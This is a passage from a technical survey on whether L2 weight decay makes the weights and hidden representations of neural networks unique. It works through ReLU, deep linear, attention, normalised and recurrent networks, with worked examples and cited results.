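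No ReLU network with one hidden layer can produce these scores with a lower total strength. The sum of the scores for the two inputs whose answer is 1, minus the sum for the other two, must be 2.83. Each neuron can contribute at most 1.41 times its strength to this difference, so the strengths must add up to at least 2.

The penalty therefore rules out four of the six functions and leaves the other two tied. In one, the hidden neurons are active only for inputs whose answer is 1, and in the other, only for inputs whose answer is 0. Both are easy to read, but a person would describe them in opposite ways. The networks that learned these two functions were also the two most common groups in the experiment, making up 171 of the 296 networks, although training minimised only the classification error.

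Ties like this one lead to further ties in wider networks. Suppose we place two tied networks side by side in one layer, multiplying all the weights of the first by $\sqrt t$ and those of the second by $\sqrt{1-t}$. The output, the penalty and the RSM all become weighted averages of the originals. If the error is a convex function of the output, as the usual measures of error are, the combined network is as good as either one. A wide layer therefore has either one optimal RSM or infinitely many. This agrees with Dorrell and colleagues' convexity result in *Convex Efficient Coding*, which also covers wide ReLU layers trained with an L2 penalty.

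In the XOR example, penalising the output bias would break the tie. An equal mixture of the two networks needs no output bias, so it would have the lowest penalty, though it requires four neurons.

### Fitting points on a line

Theorists have worked out which functions have the smallest weights when the network has one input. Most add an unpenalised linear term to the network, which simplifies the mathematics. If biases are unpenalised too, a neuron's strength is how much it changes the slope of the output, so the network with the smallest weights is the one whose slope changes least in total.

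*Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D* (Hanin, 2021) describes all the best fits in this setting. They depend on whether the slope rises or falls at each data point when straight lines join neighbouring points. If the slope rises at one of two neighbouring points and falls at the other, every best fit follows the straight line between them. If it rises at both, the fit can be any convex curve made of straight pieces that lies between the joining line and the extensions of the lines on either side. If it falls at both, the same holds for concave curves.

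For example, suppose the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3 have targets 0, 0, 1 and 3. The slopes are 0, 1 and 2, so the slope rises at both middle points. One fit bends at each of them:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2).$$

Another bends once, halfway between them:

$$2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1.5).$$

| Fit | Neurons | Sum of squares without biases | Sum of squares with biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bends at 1 and 2 | 2 | 4 | 7.30 |
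| Bends at 1.5 | 1 | 4 | 7.21 |

If the L2 penalty excludes biases, it is the same for both fits. At an input of 1.5, the first network outputs 0.5 and the second outputs 0. The hidden representations of inputs 2 and 3 have a cosine similarity of 0.89 in the first network and 1 in the second.

Hanin also proved that the choice of best fit has little effect on accuracy. If $m$ evenly spaced points between 0 and 1 come from a function whose slope is never steeper than $L$, every best fit is within $2L/m$ of that function. With 100 points and a maximum slope of 1, the error is at most 0.02. So the tied networks all predict well, but their neurons can switch on in different places.

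Penalising the biases removes the tie between functions. Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, showed that this multiplies the penalty for changing the slope at a point $x$ by $\sqrt{1+x^2}$. This factor curves upward, so one bend in the middle has a smaller penalty than two bends on either side of it. They proved that the best fit is always unique and that, under some conditions on the data, no other fit has fewer bends. In the example, the penalty for the single bend is only about 1% smaller, so training would have to get very close to the minimum for the difference to matter.

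Boursier and Flammarion argue that the result may be relevant even when the explicit penalty leaves out biases. Gradient descent updates biases and weights in the same way, so any tendency it has toward small weights should also apply to biases. A drawback of penalizing biases is that the penalty for a bend grows with its distance from zero. Adding the same number to every input can therefore change which fit the penalty selects, even though the task is essentially the same.

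A unique function does not guarantee a unique representation in these networks, because the free linear term lets any neuron turn around at no cost. For example,

$$2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1.5)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1.5-x)+2x-3 .$$

The left neuron is active for inputs 2 and 3, and the right one for 0 and 1. Both have the same strength, with or without biases. According to *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (2023), including the free linear term rarely changes which function has the smallest weights. The linear term matters much more for the RSM, because without it the neurons have to supply the linear part, which restricts the directions they can face.

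### Several outputs

Networks with two or more outputs behave differently. Again assuming one input number, a free linear term and free biases, Nakhleh and colleagues proved that joining the data points with straight lines is always a best fit, and almost always the only one. Another best fit can exist only if the slopes of all the outputs change in exactly the same proportions at two neighbouring points. This has probability zero for data drawn from any continuous distribution.

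The reason is that outputs can share neurons. If the four inputs in the previous example also have a second target, with values 0, 0, 0 and 1, joining the points with straight lines changes the slopes of the two outputs by (1, 0) at input 1 and by (1, 1) at input 2. This takes two neurons, with strengths 1 and √2, and the squared weights sum to 4.83. Keeping the single bend at 1.5 for the first output would require a separate neuron for the second, and the sum would be 6. Adding an unrelated task therefore changes how the network computes the first one.

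The selected function is unique, but its neurons may not be easy to interpret. Each neuron switches on at a training example, so reading the network would show where the examples were. If the targets contain noise, the function's slope changes at nearly every interior training point, so the network needs a neuron for almost every example. For inputs with more than one number, Nakhleh and colleagues present experiments and an approximate analysis that suggest similar behaviour, but they don't prove that the function is unique.

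### Training as a convex problem

When each input consists of many numbers, the most complete description of the best networks comes from rewriting the training problem. *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers* (Pilanci and Ergen, 2020) introduced this method for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and one output. For a given set of training inputs, there are only finitely many activation patterns, which are lists of the examples that activate a neuron. Within one pattern, a neuron's activity is a linear function of its incoming weights. The new problem has two vectors of incoming weights for each pattern, one for a positive readout weight and one for a negative one. It requires each vector to match its pattern and penalises the sum of the vectors' lengths.

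This problem is convex, and it has the same lowest loss as the original problem if the hidden layer is wide enough. One more neuron than there are training examples is always enough. *The Hidden Convex Optimization Landscape of Regularized Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Wang, Lacotte and Pilanci, 2020) shows how to construct every optimal network from the solutions of a convex problem of this kind.

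Mishkin and Pilanci used the method to describe how optimal networks can differ. For a given penalty strength and the usual squared error, all optimal networks give the same outputs on the training examples. Apart from copies and reordering, the incoming weights of each neuron that can be active have a fixed direction, so only the neurons' strengths can vary. The optimal network is unique in this sense if the candidate neurons' activities on the training examples are linearly independent. There cannot be more independent lists of activities than examples, so the convex problem always has ties when there are more candidate neurons than examples.

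All the optimal networks also have the same sum of squared weights, so the L2 penalty cannot break the remaining ties. Yet networks with the same training outputs and the same penalty can compute very different functions. Mishkin and Pilanci searched the sets of optimal networks for ten small classification datasets. On four of them, the best and worst networks they found differed in test accuracy by at least 20 percentage points. On a dataset about horses with colic, the median accuracy ranged from 59% to 85%. They used the test labels to find the best networks, so an ordinary user could not have selected them.

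The same theory gives an algorithm for removing redundant neurons. If one neuron's activity on the training examples is a weighted sum of the others', the algorithm adjusts the neurons' strengths until one reaches zero, without changing the training outputs or the penalty. It repeats this until the remaining neurons' activities are linearly independent, which leaves at most as many neurons as there are examples. This removes copies that don't increase the penalty and could make a network easier to read. However, different starting networks may lead to different final ones, and removing neurons may change the output on new inputs.

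The convex problem is usually far too large to solve exactly. The number of activation patterns can grow roughly as $r(n/r)^r$ for $n$ examples whose inputs span $r$ dimensions. With 1,000 examples and 50 dimensions, that is more than $10^{66}$. As *Implicit Convex Regularizers of CNN Architectures* (2020) notes, the solving time is polynomial in the number of examples if $r$ is fixed, but exponential in the number of input dimensions if the data vary in all of them.

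## Deeper feedforward networks

Adding hidden layers gives a network more ways to compute the same function, and an L2 penalty then acts on all the layers at once. In a deep linear network, the penalty still fixes the RSM of every hidden layer. No comparable general theorem exists for deep ReLU networks, and in some simple examples, different solutions tie for the lowest penalty.

### Deep linear networks

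A linear network with $L$ weight matrices computes the map $M=W_L\cdots W_1$. The smallest possible sum of squared weights for that map is

$$\min_{W_L\cdots W_1=M}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\lVert W_\ell\rVert^2=L\sum_i s_i^{2/L},$$

where the $s_i$ are the singular values of $M$. Garrod and Keating (2024), in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, describe this as a well-known result. It is easy to check for a single channel that passes through one weight in each layer. The weights must multiply to $s$, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they all have size $s^{1/L}$. With two layers, the formula gives twice the nuclear norm.

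In a solution with the smallest weights, every layer contributes equally to each channel's strength. After layer $\ell$, the RSM is

$$X^{\top}VS^{2\ell/L}V^{\top}X .$$

This formula depends only on the training inputs and the map, so all minimum-weight-norm solutions for that map have the same RSM in every layer. The activations of each hidden layer can still be rotated freely.

Suppose a network with four weight matrices, and so three hidden layers, learns the two-item task, whose map is diag(4, 1). Each matrix multiplies item A's activity by $4^{1/4}$, or about 1.41, and item B's by 1. The squared weights sum to 3 in each matrix and 12 in total. The ratio of A's squared activity to B's is 2:1 in the first hidden layer, 4:1 in the second and 8:1 in the third. In a network with two weight matrices, the only hidden layer has a ratio of 4:1. A layer's geometry therefore depends on its position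 and the network's depth, even for the same task. Someone who used the ratio to judge how strongly the task depends on each item would get a different answer from each layer.

Depth also strengthens the preference for maps with few channels. With two layers, a map with singular values 3 and 3 has the same minimum penalty, 12, as a map with the single singular value 6. With four layers, the first map's minimum penalty is 13.9 and the second's is 9.8. As $L$ grows, $s^{2/L}$ approaches 1 for every nonzero $s$, so the penalty divided by $L$ approaches the map's rank, which is its number of nonzero singular values.

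This can remove weak parts of a task while barely changing the strong ones. With the same penalised loss as before and $\lambda=0.3$, the best two-layer network for the two-item task computes diag(3.7, 0.7), and the best four-layer network computes diag(3.85, 0). The deeper network is more accurate on item A but outputs zero for item B.

The loss is also no longer convex in the map. In the four-layer network, item B's best strength shrinks gradually to about 0.67 as $\lambda$ rises, then jumps to zero when $\lambda$ passes 0.27. Even when $\lambda$ is below 0.27, zero strength is a local minimum where gradient descent could get stuck, because strengthening a very weak channel raises the penalty more than it lowers the error.

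Starting with large enough random weights can avoid this problem. In *Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks*, Laus, Parkinson and colleagues (2025) studied networks that reconstruct signals from a smaller number of measurements, when all the signals lie in an unknown low-dimensional subspace. They proved that, if the hidden layers are wide enough, gradient descent with weight decay very probably reaches an accurate approximate solution, though not necessarily the exact minimum. The training error falls quickly at first, then weight decay slowly shrinks the network's response to directions that never occur in the training measurements, which removes one source of misleading hidden activity.

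### How neighbouring layers shape a representation

For nonlinear networks, Jacot, Hongler and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Learning in L2-regularized DNNs*, rewrote the penalised loss in terms of hidden representations instead of weights. Let $Z_\ell$ hold the activity of layer $\ell$ on all the training examples before the activation function, and $Z_\ell^{\sigma}$ the activity after it, with an extra constant entry for the bias. Each weight matrix is the sum of two parts. One part turns $Z_{\ell-1}^{\sigma}$ into $Z_\ell$, and the other has no effect on any training example. An L2 penalty removes the second part, so the smallest weights that produce a given set of representations are

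$$W_\ell=Z_\ell\,(Z_{\ell-1}^{\sigma})^{+},$$

where $^+$ stands for the pseudoinverse, a generalisation of the matrix inverse. The loss becomes

$$C(Z_L)+\lambda\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\lVert Z_\ell\,(Z_{\ell-1}^{\sigma})^{+}\rVert^2 ,$$

where $C$ measures the error of the outputs.

Each hidden layer appears in only two terms of the sum, one shared with the layer before it and one with the layer after it. In the four-layer linear network, item A's activity has size 1.41 in the first hidden layer and 2.83 in the third. If its size in the second is $z$, the weights on either side contribute

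$$\left(\frac{z}{1.41}\right)^2+\left(\frac{2.83}{z}\right)^2$$

to the penalty. Small activity keeps the first term low, large activity keeps the second term low, and the sum is smallest at $z=2$.

Jacot and colleagues call these two effects attraction and repulsion. The term shared with the previous layer pulls the representations toward zero, and so toward each other, especially along directions in which the previous layer has little activity. The term shared with the next layer pushes them apart along directions needed to produce that layer. Each layer therefore keeps enough information to produce the next one and little else. This supports the premise that the selected representation reflects the task, but mainly for later layers. In the linear case, the geometry of the early layers stays close to that of the inputs.

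For ReLU networks, Jacot and colleagues expressed the penalty through RSMs alone. If $K_\ell$ and $K_\ell^{\sigma}$ are a layer's RSMs before and after the activation function, the layer's contribution is the trace of $K_\ell(K_{\ell-1}^{\sigma})^{+}$. Rearrangements of neurons that preserve both RSMs then no longer count as different solutions, which looks promising for a uniqueness theorem. However, the contribution is essentially a ratio between neighbouring layers, and a ratio of two positive quantities is not a convex function of the pair. The loss is convex in one hidden layer's RSMs if the others stay fixed, but not in all of them together. The argument that every local minimum is a global one, which works for a single wide hidden layer, therefore fails for deeper networks.

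The same method gives an upper bound on how many neurons a layer can usefully have. With $N$ training examples, a layer's two RSMs contain $N(N+1)$ independent numbers between them. Jacot and colleagues proved that widening the hidden layers beyond $N(N+1)$ neurons cannot lower the minimum loss. They also constructed a dataset for which a network with one hidden layer needs at least $N^2/4$ neurons to reach the minimum loss, so no general bound could be much smaller.

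Ordinary data seem to need far fewer neurons than the bound. For 1,000 images of handwritten digits, the bound is about a million neurons per layer, but the loss stopped improving beyond about 10, although Jacot and colleagues could not be certain that training had found the minimum. They also trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons each on 42 images of sevens, eights and nines. In each layer, the neurons clustered into about three groups, and neurons in the same group had nearly proportional activity. A person would then have about three response patterns per layer to interpret instead of 50.

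### Low rank and neural collapse

Late in training, many classifiers develop a structure called neural collapse. In the last hidden layer, the representations of all training inputs in a class converge to one point, and the points for different classes are evenly arranged, for example at right angles to each other. The same structure in earlier layers is called deep neural collapse.

Theorists often study it by modelling only the last few layers. They assume the earlier layers can produce any activity, so they treat the activity entering the last layers as freely adjustable and penalise it along with the weights. In this model, keeping ten classes at right angles to each other requires ten dimensions in every layer, which conflicts with the preference for low rank.

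*Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2024) showed that a code with fewer dimensions can have a lower loss. For ten classes, the code uses five groups of neurons and gives each class a different pair of groups. Five groups form ten pairs, and each group is active for four classes. The intermediate layers therefore have rank 5 instead of 10. In the last hidden layer, the ReLU restores the missing dimensions, so the readout can tell all ten classes apart. Each neuron in that layer corresponds to a pair of groups and is active only for the three classes whose pairs share no group with its own.

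Garrod and Keating proved a similar result for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, but with linear layers. The table shows how many layers and classes each model must have before neural collapse stops being optimal. It counts only the layers in the model.

| Model | Neural collapse is optimal | A low-rank code has a lower loss |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU layers, squared error (Súkeník and colleagues) | 2 classes, or 2 layers | 3 layers and at least 10 classes, or at least 4 layers and 6 classes |
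| Linear layers, cross-entropy (Garrod and Keating) | 1 layer | 2 layers and at least 6 classes, or at least 3 layers and 4 classes |

With many layers, the optimal code in the linear model can have very few dimensions. Garrod and Keating proved that, if the penalty weakens fast enough as depth increases, at most two singular values of the optimal output remain significant, however many classes there are. Two dimensions are enough because the classes can be arranged around a circle, with each class scoring highest in its own direction. With 100 evenly spaced classes, neighbours would have a cosine similarity of 0.998. If the penalty weakens too slowly, the optimal output shrinks toward zero and the network stops distinguishing between the classes.

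Low-rank codes also create ties between solutions. The classes in these models are interchangeable, so swapping the codes of two classes, along with the matching readout weights, does not change the loss. Under neural collapse, the swap does not change the similarities between classes either. In the pair code, however, two classes have a cosine similarity of 0.5 if they share a group and 0 otherwise, so reassigning the pairs can produce 30,240 different RSMs, all with the same loss and penalty.

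Súkeník and colleagues did not prove that the pair code is the best one possible, but the problem is not limited to that code. A nonzero RSM that treats ten classes alike can only have rank 1, 9 or 10. If the best code has a rank from 2 to 8, swapping classes must therefore produce other RSMs that are just as good. Real images could break these ties because some classes look more alike than others. In the model, though, which digits share a group is arbitrary, and a person who looked for a reason would be misled.

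### What collapsed layers keep and erase

If neural collapse put the class directions at right angles, the collapsed layer would be easy to read, since each class would have its own direction. But a collapsed layer contains no information about a training input except its class. If a classifier recognised cows partly by the grass around them, the collapsed layer would show only that the image was classed as a cow. Anyone studying the role of the grass would have to look at earlier layers.

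Low-rank codes also erase these details. Súkeník and colleagues proved that every optimal solution of their simplified model gives all the training inputs in a class the same representation in the last hidden layer. For earlier layers, they proved this only approximately, using a smoothed version of ReLU. In *Provable Emergence of Deep Neural Collapse and Low-Rank Bias*, Zangrando, Deidda and colleagues (2024) studied full feedforward networks and residual networks, whose layers add their output to their input. They proved that collapse within classes is optimal in these networks when weight decay is small and the network meets certain constraints.

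They also explained why collapse and low rank occur together. Wherever the gradient of the penalised loss is zero, each weight matrix is proportional to the gradient of the training error with respect to that matrix. Each training example contributes a matrix of rank 1 to this gradient. If the activity entering a layer takes only ten distinct values, one for each class, the gradient and the weights both have rank at most 10. When the collapse is only approximate, the weight matrix's distance from a matrix of rank 10 is at most proportional to the remaining variation within classes, divided by the strength of the weight decay. A layer with 1,000 neurons would then have only about ten important directions to examine.

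Low rank appears in trained networks as well. Súkeník and colleagues attached five fully connected layers to ResNet20, an image classifier, and trained the whole network with ordinary but strong weight decay. For ten classes of small photographs, the class averages in the third of these layers had rank 8 or 9. For handwritten digits, the rank was between 5 and 7, and training sometimes found the pair code. The inputs of each class collapsed together in all five layers. For the photographs, the effective number of dimensions was about 9.0, 7.5, 6.9, 7.0 and 7.7 in successive layers, so the network had a bottleneck in the middle. (A similar preference for low rank affects attention heads.)

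Weaker weight decay and wider layers made neural collapse with right angles more likely in these experiments, even though collapse had a higher penalised loss. Garrod and Keating's explanation is that, when the penalty is small, some collapsed solutions have no direction in which the loss curves downward, so training can settle there. As the network gets wider, the set of collapsed solutions also gains dimensions faster than the set of low-rank solutions, which may make collapsed solutions easier to find. A stronger L2 penalty could therefore make a classifier harder to interpret, by replacing separate directions for the classes with an arbitrary shared code.

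### Hidden symmetries

Another obstacle to a general uniqueness theorem is that nobody has a complete list of the weight settings that give a deep ReLU network the same function. Reordering and rescaling neurons always preserve the function. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, call any other change that does so a hidden symmetry, and they describe four ways in which one can arise:

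- A neuron may never be active, in which case small changes to its weights have no effect.
- Two neurons in neighbouring layers may never be active at the same time, so the weight between them does not matter.
- A later layer may output zero for a whole region of inputs and hide whatever the earlier layers computed there.
- The activity in a layer may lie in a subspace, so the next layer's weights can change in directions outside it.

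An L2 penalty removes some of this freedom. It shrinks all the weights of a permanently inactive neuron to zero and removes any part of the weights that acts only outside the subspace. The weight between two neurons that are never active together can be harder to remove, because if it is negative and keeps the second neuron off, shrinking it too far would turn that neuron on and change the function.

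Grigsby and colleagues estimated how common hidden symmetries are by counting the independent ways in which small weight changes can alter a network's function. If this number is below its maximum, the network has continuous symmetries beyond rescaling. They tested 5,000 random networks of each shape, with as many inputs as neurons per hidden layer. With four layers of weights, 25% of networks of width 5 reached the maximum, 48% of width 10 and 66% of width 15. With six layers, the shares were 1%, 3% and 5%. The method can underestimate the count, and the networks were small and untrained, but the results suggest that hidden symmetries quickly become more common with depth.

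### When the function determines the weights

Many deep networks have no hidden symmetries, meaning that the function determines the weights up to reordering and rescaling. Grillo and Montúfar (2026) proved in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* that every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer has a whole region of such weight settings. The "most" in the title refers to architectures, and the region may contain only a small share of the possible weights.

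In this region, an L2 penalty removes the remaining freedom to rescale neurons. Rescaling multiplies each weight by one neuron's factor and divides it by another's. The sum of squared weights is a sum of exponentials in the logarithms of these factors, so it is convex. It has exactly one minimum as long as nonzero weights connect every neuron to the input and the output. Unlike in linear networks, the penalty therefore selects a single hidden representation in every layer, up to the order of the neurons, among all the networks of that architecture that compute the function.

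Outside this region, the penalty may not fix even the RSM. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, found a symmetry that changes only biases. It can occur when the second hidden layer is inactive wherever a neuron in the first layer switches on, which hides the switching point. For example, these two networks have two hidden layers of one neuron each, and both compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$:

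$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-1)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x+2)-3).$$

The first hidden neuron switches on at 0 in the left network and at −2 in the right one. For the inputs 0 and 2, its activities are 0 and 2 on the left, with a product of 0, and 2 and 4 on the right, with a product of 8. All the weights, including the readout weight, are 1 in both networks, and their squares sum to 3. No network with three layers of weights can compute this function with a smaller sum. If the L2 penalty leaves out biases, these two networks are tied with infinitely many others that have different RSMs. Penalising the biases would break the tie. With the weights held at 1, the penalty is smallest when both biases are −0.5, and the first neuron then switches on at 0.5.

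Gegenfurtner and colleagues also gave the first complete description of the equivalent weights for a class of deeper ReLU networks. It covers almost all weight settings in networks with two hidden layers, provided the first is no wider than the input. The function determines the weights unless a neuron in the second layer is never active or always active, or the second layer hides a switching point in the way just described. If both hidden layers have ten neurons, the function determines between 99.0% and 99.5% of weight settings, measured by volume.

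The description does not extend easily to deeper networks. Gegenfurtner and colleagues constructed networks in which each pair of neighbouring layers is identifiable by itself but the whole network is not, so a proof cannot treat the layers two at a time. The number of activation patterns to check may also grow exponentially with the width of the first layer.

Networks with polynomial activation functions, such as the cube of the input, are easier to analyse. According to Gegenfurtner and colleagues, Usevich and others showed in 2025 that checking neighbouring layers is enough to establish identifiability for these networks. If the power is high enough, then for almost all weight settings the function determines the weights up to reordering and rescaling.

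Removing redundant neurons makes the weights essentially unique in tanh networks with one hidden layer, but not in deep ReLU networks. Grillo and Montúfar showed that deep ReLU networks can have continuous hidden symmetries even when no smaller version of the network computes the same function.

An L2 penalty may also lead to networks that these identifiability theorems don't cover. Grillo and Montúfar's results for typical weights assume that the weight matrices and their products have the highest possible rank. An L2 penalty favours low rank, and in Jacot and colleagues' experiments it left many neurons with nearly proportional activity. A theorem's conditions can therefore hold for almost all weight settings but fail for the ones that the penalty selects. A uniqueness theorem for penalised deep networks would need to allow redundant neurons and show only that the RSMs are unique.

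## Attention, normalisation and recurrence

Many current networks have features that the theorems on feedforward networks leave out. Attention layers move information between positions in a text or image, and normalisation rescales activity to a standard size. Recurrent networks reuse the same weights at every time step. An L2 penalty has a different effect in each case.

### Attention heads

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, keeps a vector for each token (a word or part of a word). An attention head determines how much information each token takes from the others. It multiplies the vectors by a query matrix $W_Q$ and a key matrix $W_K$. The score for token $i$ taking information from token $j$ is the inner product of $i$'s query and $j$'s key:

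$$(W_Kx_j)^{\top}(W_Qx_i)=x_j^{\top}Mx_i,\qquad M=W_K^{\top}W_Q .$$

A function called softmax turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

The attention scores depend on $W_Q$ and $W_K$ only through the product $M$, so the algebra of the two-layer linear network applies even though the rest of the transformer is nonlinear. Any solution to the two-item task can be turned into an attention head by using its incoming weights as $W_Q$ and its transposed readout weights as $W_K$. The solutions with penalties of 10 and 15 become heads with identical scores. An L2 penalty favours the first head, which is the only one of the two where the tokens (1, 0) and (0, 1) have orthogonal queries.

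Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, proved that this works for any differentiable loss. Let $G$ be the gradient of the training loss with respect to $M$, and let the penalty be $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}$ times the sum of squared weights. Wherever the gradient of the penalised loss is zero,

$$W_KG=-\lambda W_Q,\qquad W_QG^{\top}=-\lambda W_K .$$

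Multiply the first equation on the right by $W_Q^{\top}$. Then transpose the second and multiply it on the left by $W_K$. Both left-hand sides become $W_KGW_Q^{\top}$, so

$$W_QW_Q^{\top}=W_KW_K^{\top}.$$

This is the same balance condition as before, and under it the penalty equals $\lambda$ times the nuclear norm of $M$. Kobayashi and colleagues also showed that the local minima of the two penalised losses match, provided $M$ is restricted to the ranks a head of that size can produce.

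If $M=USV^{\top}$, the balanced matrices are

$$W_Q=R\sqrt S\,V^{\top},\qquad W_K=R\sqrt S\,U^{\top},$$

where $R$ is any rotation or reflection. For given token vectors and a given $M$, the RSM of the queries is therefore unique, and so is the RSM of the keys. The individual coordinates are not. The same holds for the other two matrices in the head, which determine what information it passes on and also act only through their product.

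An L2 penalty discourages duplicate attention heads, although it doesn't discourage duplicate neurons in a ReLU layer. If we replace a head with two copies, each can output half as much, but each needs the full $M$ to produce the same attention weights. Suppose $M$ has nuclear norm 5 and the head's other product has nuclear norm 3. The smallest possible sum of squared weights is then 16 for the single head and 26 for the two copies.

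No theorem shows that the penalty selects a single $M$. The training loss is generally not convex in $M$, and the token vectors depend on earlier layers. In an attention-only transformer without normalisation, each layer adds its output to the token vectors, so one can apply the same rotation to all the vectors and adjust every matrix that reads or writes them without changing the model's output or the sum of squared weights. An L2 penalty therefore does not make individual coordinates of a token's vector meaningful.

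Many language models, including Llama 2, also rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on the token's position. The scores then depend on a different product for each distance between tokens, which the nuclear-norm theorem does not directly cover. But this positional rotation also removes most of the free rotation. It turns each pair of coordinates at a different speed, so only rotations within a pair leave all the scores unchanged. A head with 128 dimensions then has 64 free angles instead of 8,128.

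### How low the rank gets

A nuclear-norm penalty favours low rank, which would leave fewer directions for a person to examine in each head. Kobayashi and colleagues measured rank with a "pseudo-rank", the share of singular values, counted from the largest, needed to reach 95% of their sum. They trained a language model with 125 million weights and an image transformer, varying the weight decay only in the attention layers. Stronger decay lowered the pseudo-rank of both products, and even the common setting of 0.1 lowered it noticeably compared with no decay.

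Weight decay in the attention layers affected performance only slightly. With a decay of 0.25 in the other layers, the language model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 11.63 with no attention decay, 11.52 with 0.1 and 11.58 with 0.25. The difference between the last two is close to the variation between training runs.

These models used AdamW, which the theorem does not cover. Under idealised continuous gradient descent, the imbalance $W_QW_Q^{\top}-W_KW_K^{\top}$ shrinks exactly as $e^{-2\lambda t}$. With a learning rate of 0.001 and $\lambda=0.1$, about 14% of it would remain after 10,000 steps. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the imbalance also vanished in a small transformer trained with AdamW, and sooner with stronger decay. They also found nearly balanced matrices in the published weights of Llama 2. These results are evidence of balance but not of low rank, because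 two balanced matrices can both have full rank.

Later work found a much weaker effect at the usual setting. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models with up to 4 billion weights. In OLMo-2 models with a billion weights, a decay of 0.1 left both products close to full rank. A decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the query-key product but barely changed the rank of the other product. In the Llama-2 models, that other product kept its rank up to a decay of 1.0, but its rank collapsed at higher values as performance dropped sharply.

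So weight decay favours low rank in theory, but at ordinary strengths the effect may be too weak to matter. Stronger decay isn't necessarily harmful. When Han and colleagues trained on 20 tokens per weight, validation loss was lowest with a decay between 0.5 and 1.0. With 140 tokens per weight, a decay of 1.0 raised the loss from 2.61 to 2.71, though the model then did better after further training on reasoning tasks.

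Han and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to recover the sentiment of film reviews and the topic of news articles from the models' hidden activity. These classifiers were generally more accurate for models trained with stronger decay. This is no evidence that single neurons became easier to interpret, because a linear classifier uses a weighted sum of neurons, and any invertible linear map of the layer would preserve what such a sum can recover.

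### Layers that ignore the size of their weights

An L2 penalty can choose between equivalent networks only if there is a reason for their weights to differ in size, and normalisation often removes that reason. Batch normalisation subtracts the average of a neuron's input over a batch of examples and divides by its standard deviation. Layer normalisation does the same across the neurons of a layer for one example. Weight normalisation divides a neuron's incoming weights by their length. The network then usually multiplies the result by a learned gain and adds a learned shift.

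Van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, pointed out that with batch or weight normalisation, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number has no effect on its output. Under layer normalisation, this holds only if the whole weight matrix is multiplied by the same factor. For example, if a neuron with weight normalisation has incoming weights (3, 4), their length is 5. For the input (2, 1), the weighted sum is 10, and dividing by the length gives 2. With weights ten times as large, the sum is 100, the length is 50 and the result is still 2.

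| | Weights (3, 4) | Weights (30, 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Result for input (2, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Sum of squared weights | 25 | 2,500 |
| Gradient of the training loss | $g$ | $g/10$ |
| Turn from one small step of plain gradient descent | 1° | 0.01° |
| Turn from one small step of Adam | 1° | 0.1° |

Only the direction of the weights matters, and the last two rows show how far one step turns it. With plain gradient descent, the vector that is ten times longer gets a step a tenth the size, and a step of any given size turns it about a tenth as far, so it turns about a hundredth as far in total. The effective learning rate is therefore $\eta/\lVert w\rVert^2$. Adam, on which AdamW is based, largely cancels the change in the gradient's size, which makes the effective rate $\eta/\lVert w\rVert$.

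An L2 penalty keeps the weights short and the effective learning rate high. Van Laarhoven estimated the length at which shrinkage from the penalty balances growth from noisy gradients. For plain gradient descent, this length is proportional to $(\eta/\lambda)^{1/4}$, so the effective learning rate is proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$. The paper gives $\sqrt{\eta/\lambda}$, which contradicts its own formula for the length. Making the penalty four times stronger therefore doubles the effective learning rate.

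Experiments with a small image classifier supported this. Settings with the same effective learning rate had roughly the same test error, and when van Laarhoven reset the weights to length 1 after every step, the penalty's strength made little difference unless it was very large. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) reports a similar result for a larger classifier. Without weight decay, the classifier's effective learning rate fell tenfold over the first 50 epochs (passes through the training data). The effective learning rate explained nearly all of weight decay's benefit on new images.

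Normalisation removes the basis for the uniqueness theorems. The network can still compute all the same functions as its normalised weights shrink toward zero, so the penalty on those weights has no minimum and does not favour one function or representation over another. The penalty may still affect which solution training reaches by changing the effective learning rate.

With batch normalisation, an L2 penalty also fails to remove nuisance neurons. Without normalisation, the penalty gradually silences a neuron whose readout weight is zero. Batch normalisation divides the neuron's activity by its standard deviation, which restores it to full size until the incoming weights are so small that the constant added to prevent division by zero dominates the denominator. To silence the neuron, the penalty would have to include its gain and shift, which van Laarhoven's experiments did not penalise.

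How much of the attention result holds depends on where the model applies normalisation. Many transformers normalise the token vectors before they enter a head, but not the queries and keys. The sizes of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ still affect the scores in these models, so the balance argument holds. Some models also normalise the queries and keys, so making $W_Q$ ten times larger doesn't change the scores, and the link to the nuclear norm no longer holds.

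### How varied recurrent networks are

A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time. Its hidden activity at each step depends on the new input and on its own activity at the step before:

$$h_t=\tanh(W_hh_{t-1}+W_xx_t+b).$$

Two recurrent networks can solve the same task with different hidden activity and different dynamics (the rules by which that activity changes over time). *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that networks trained with identical settings learned qualitatively different solutions, which fell into a handful of classes.

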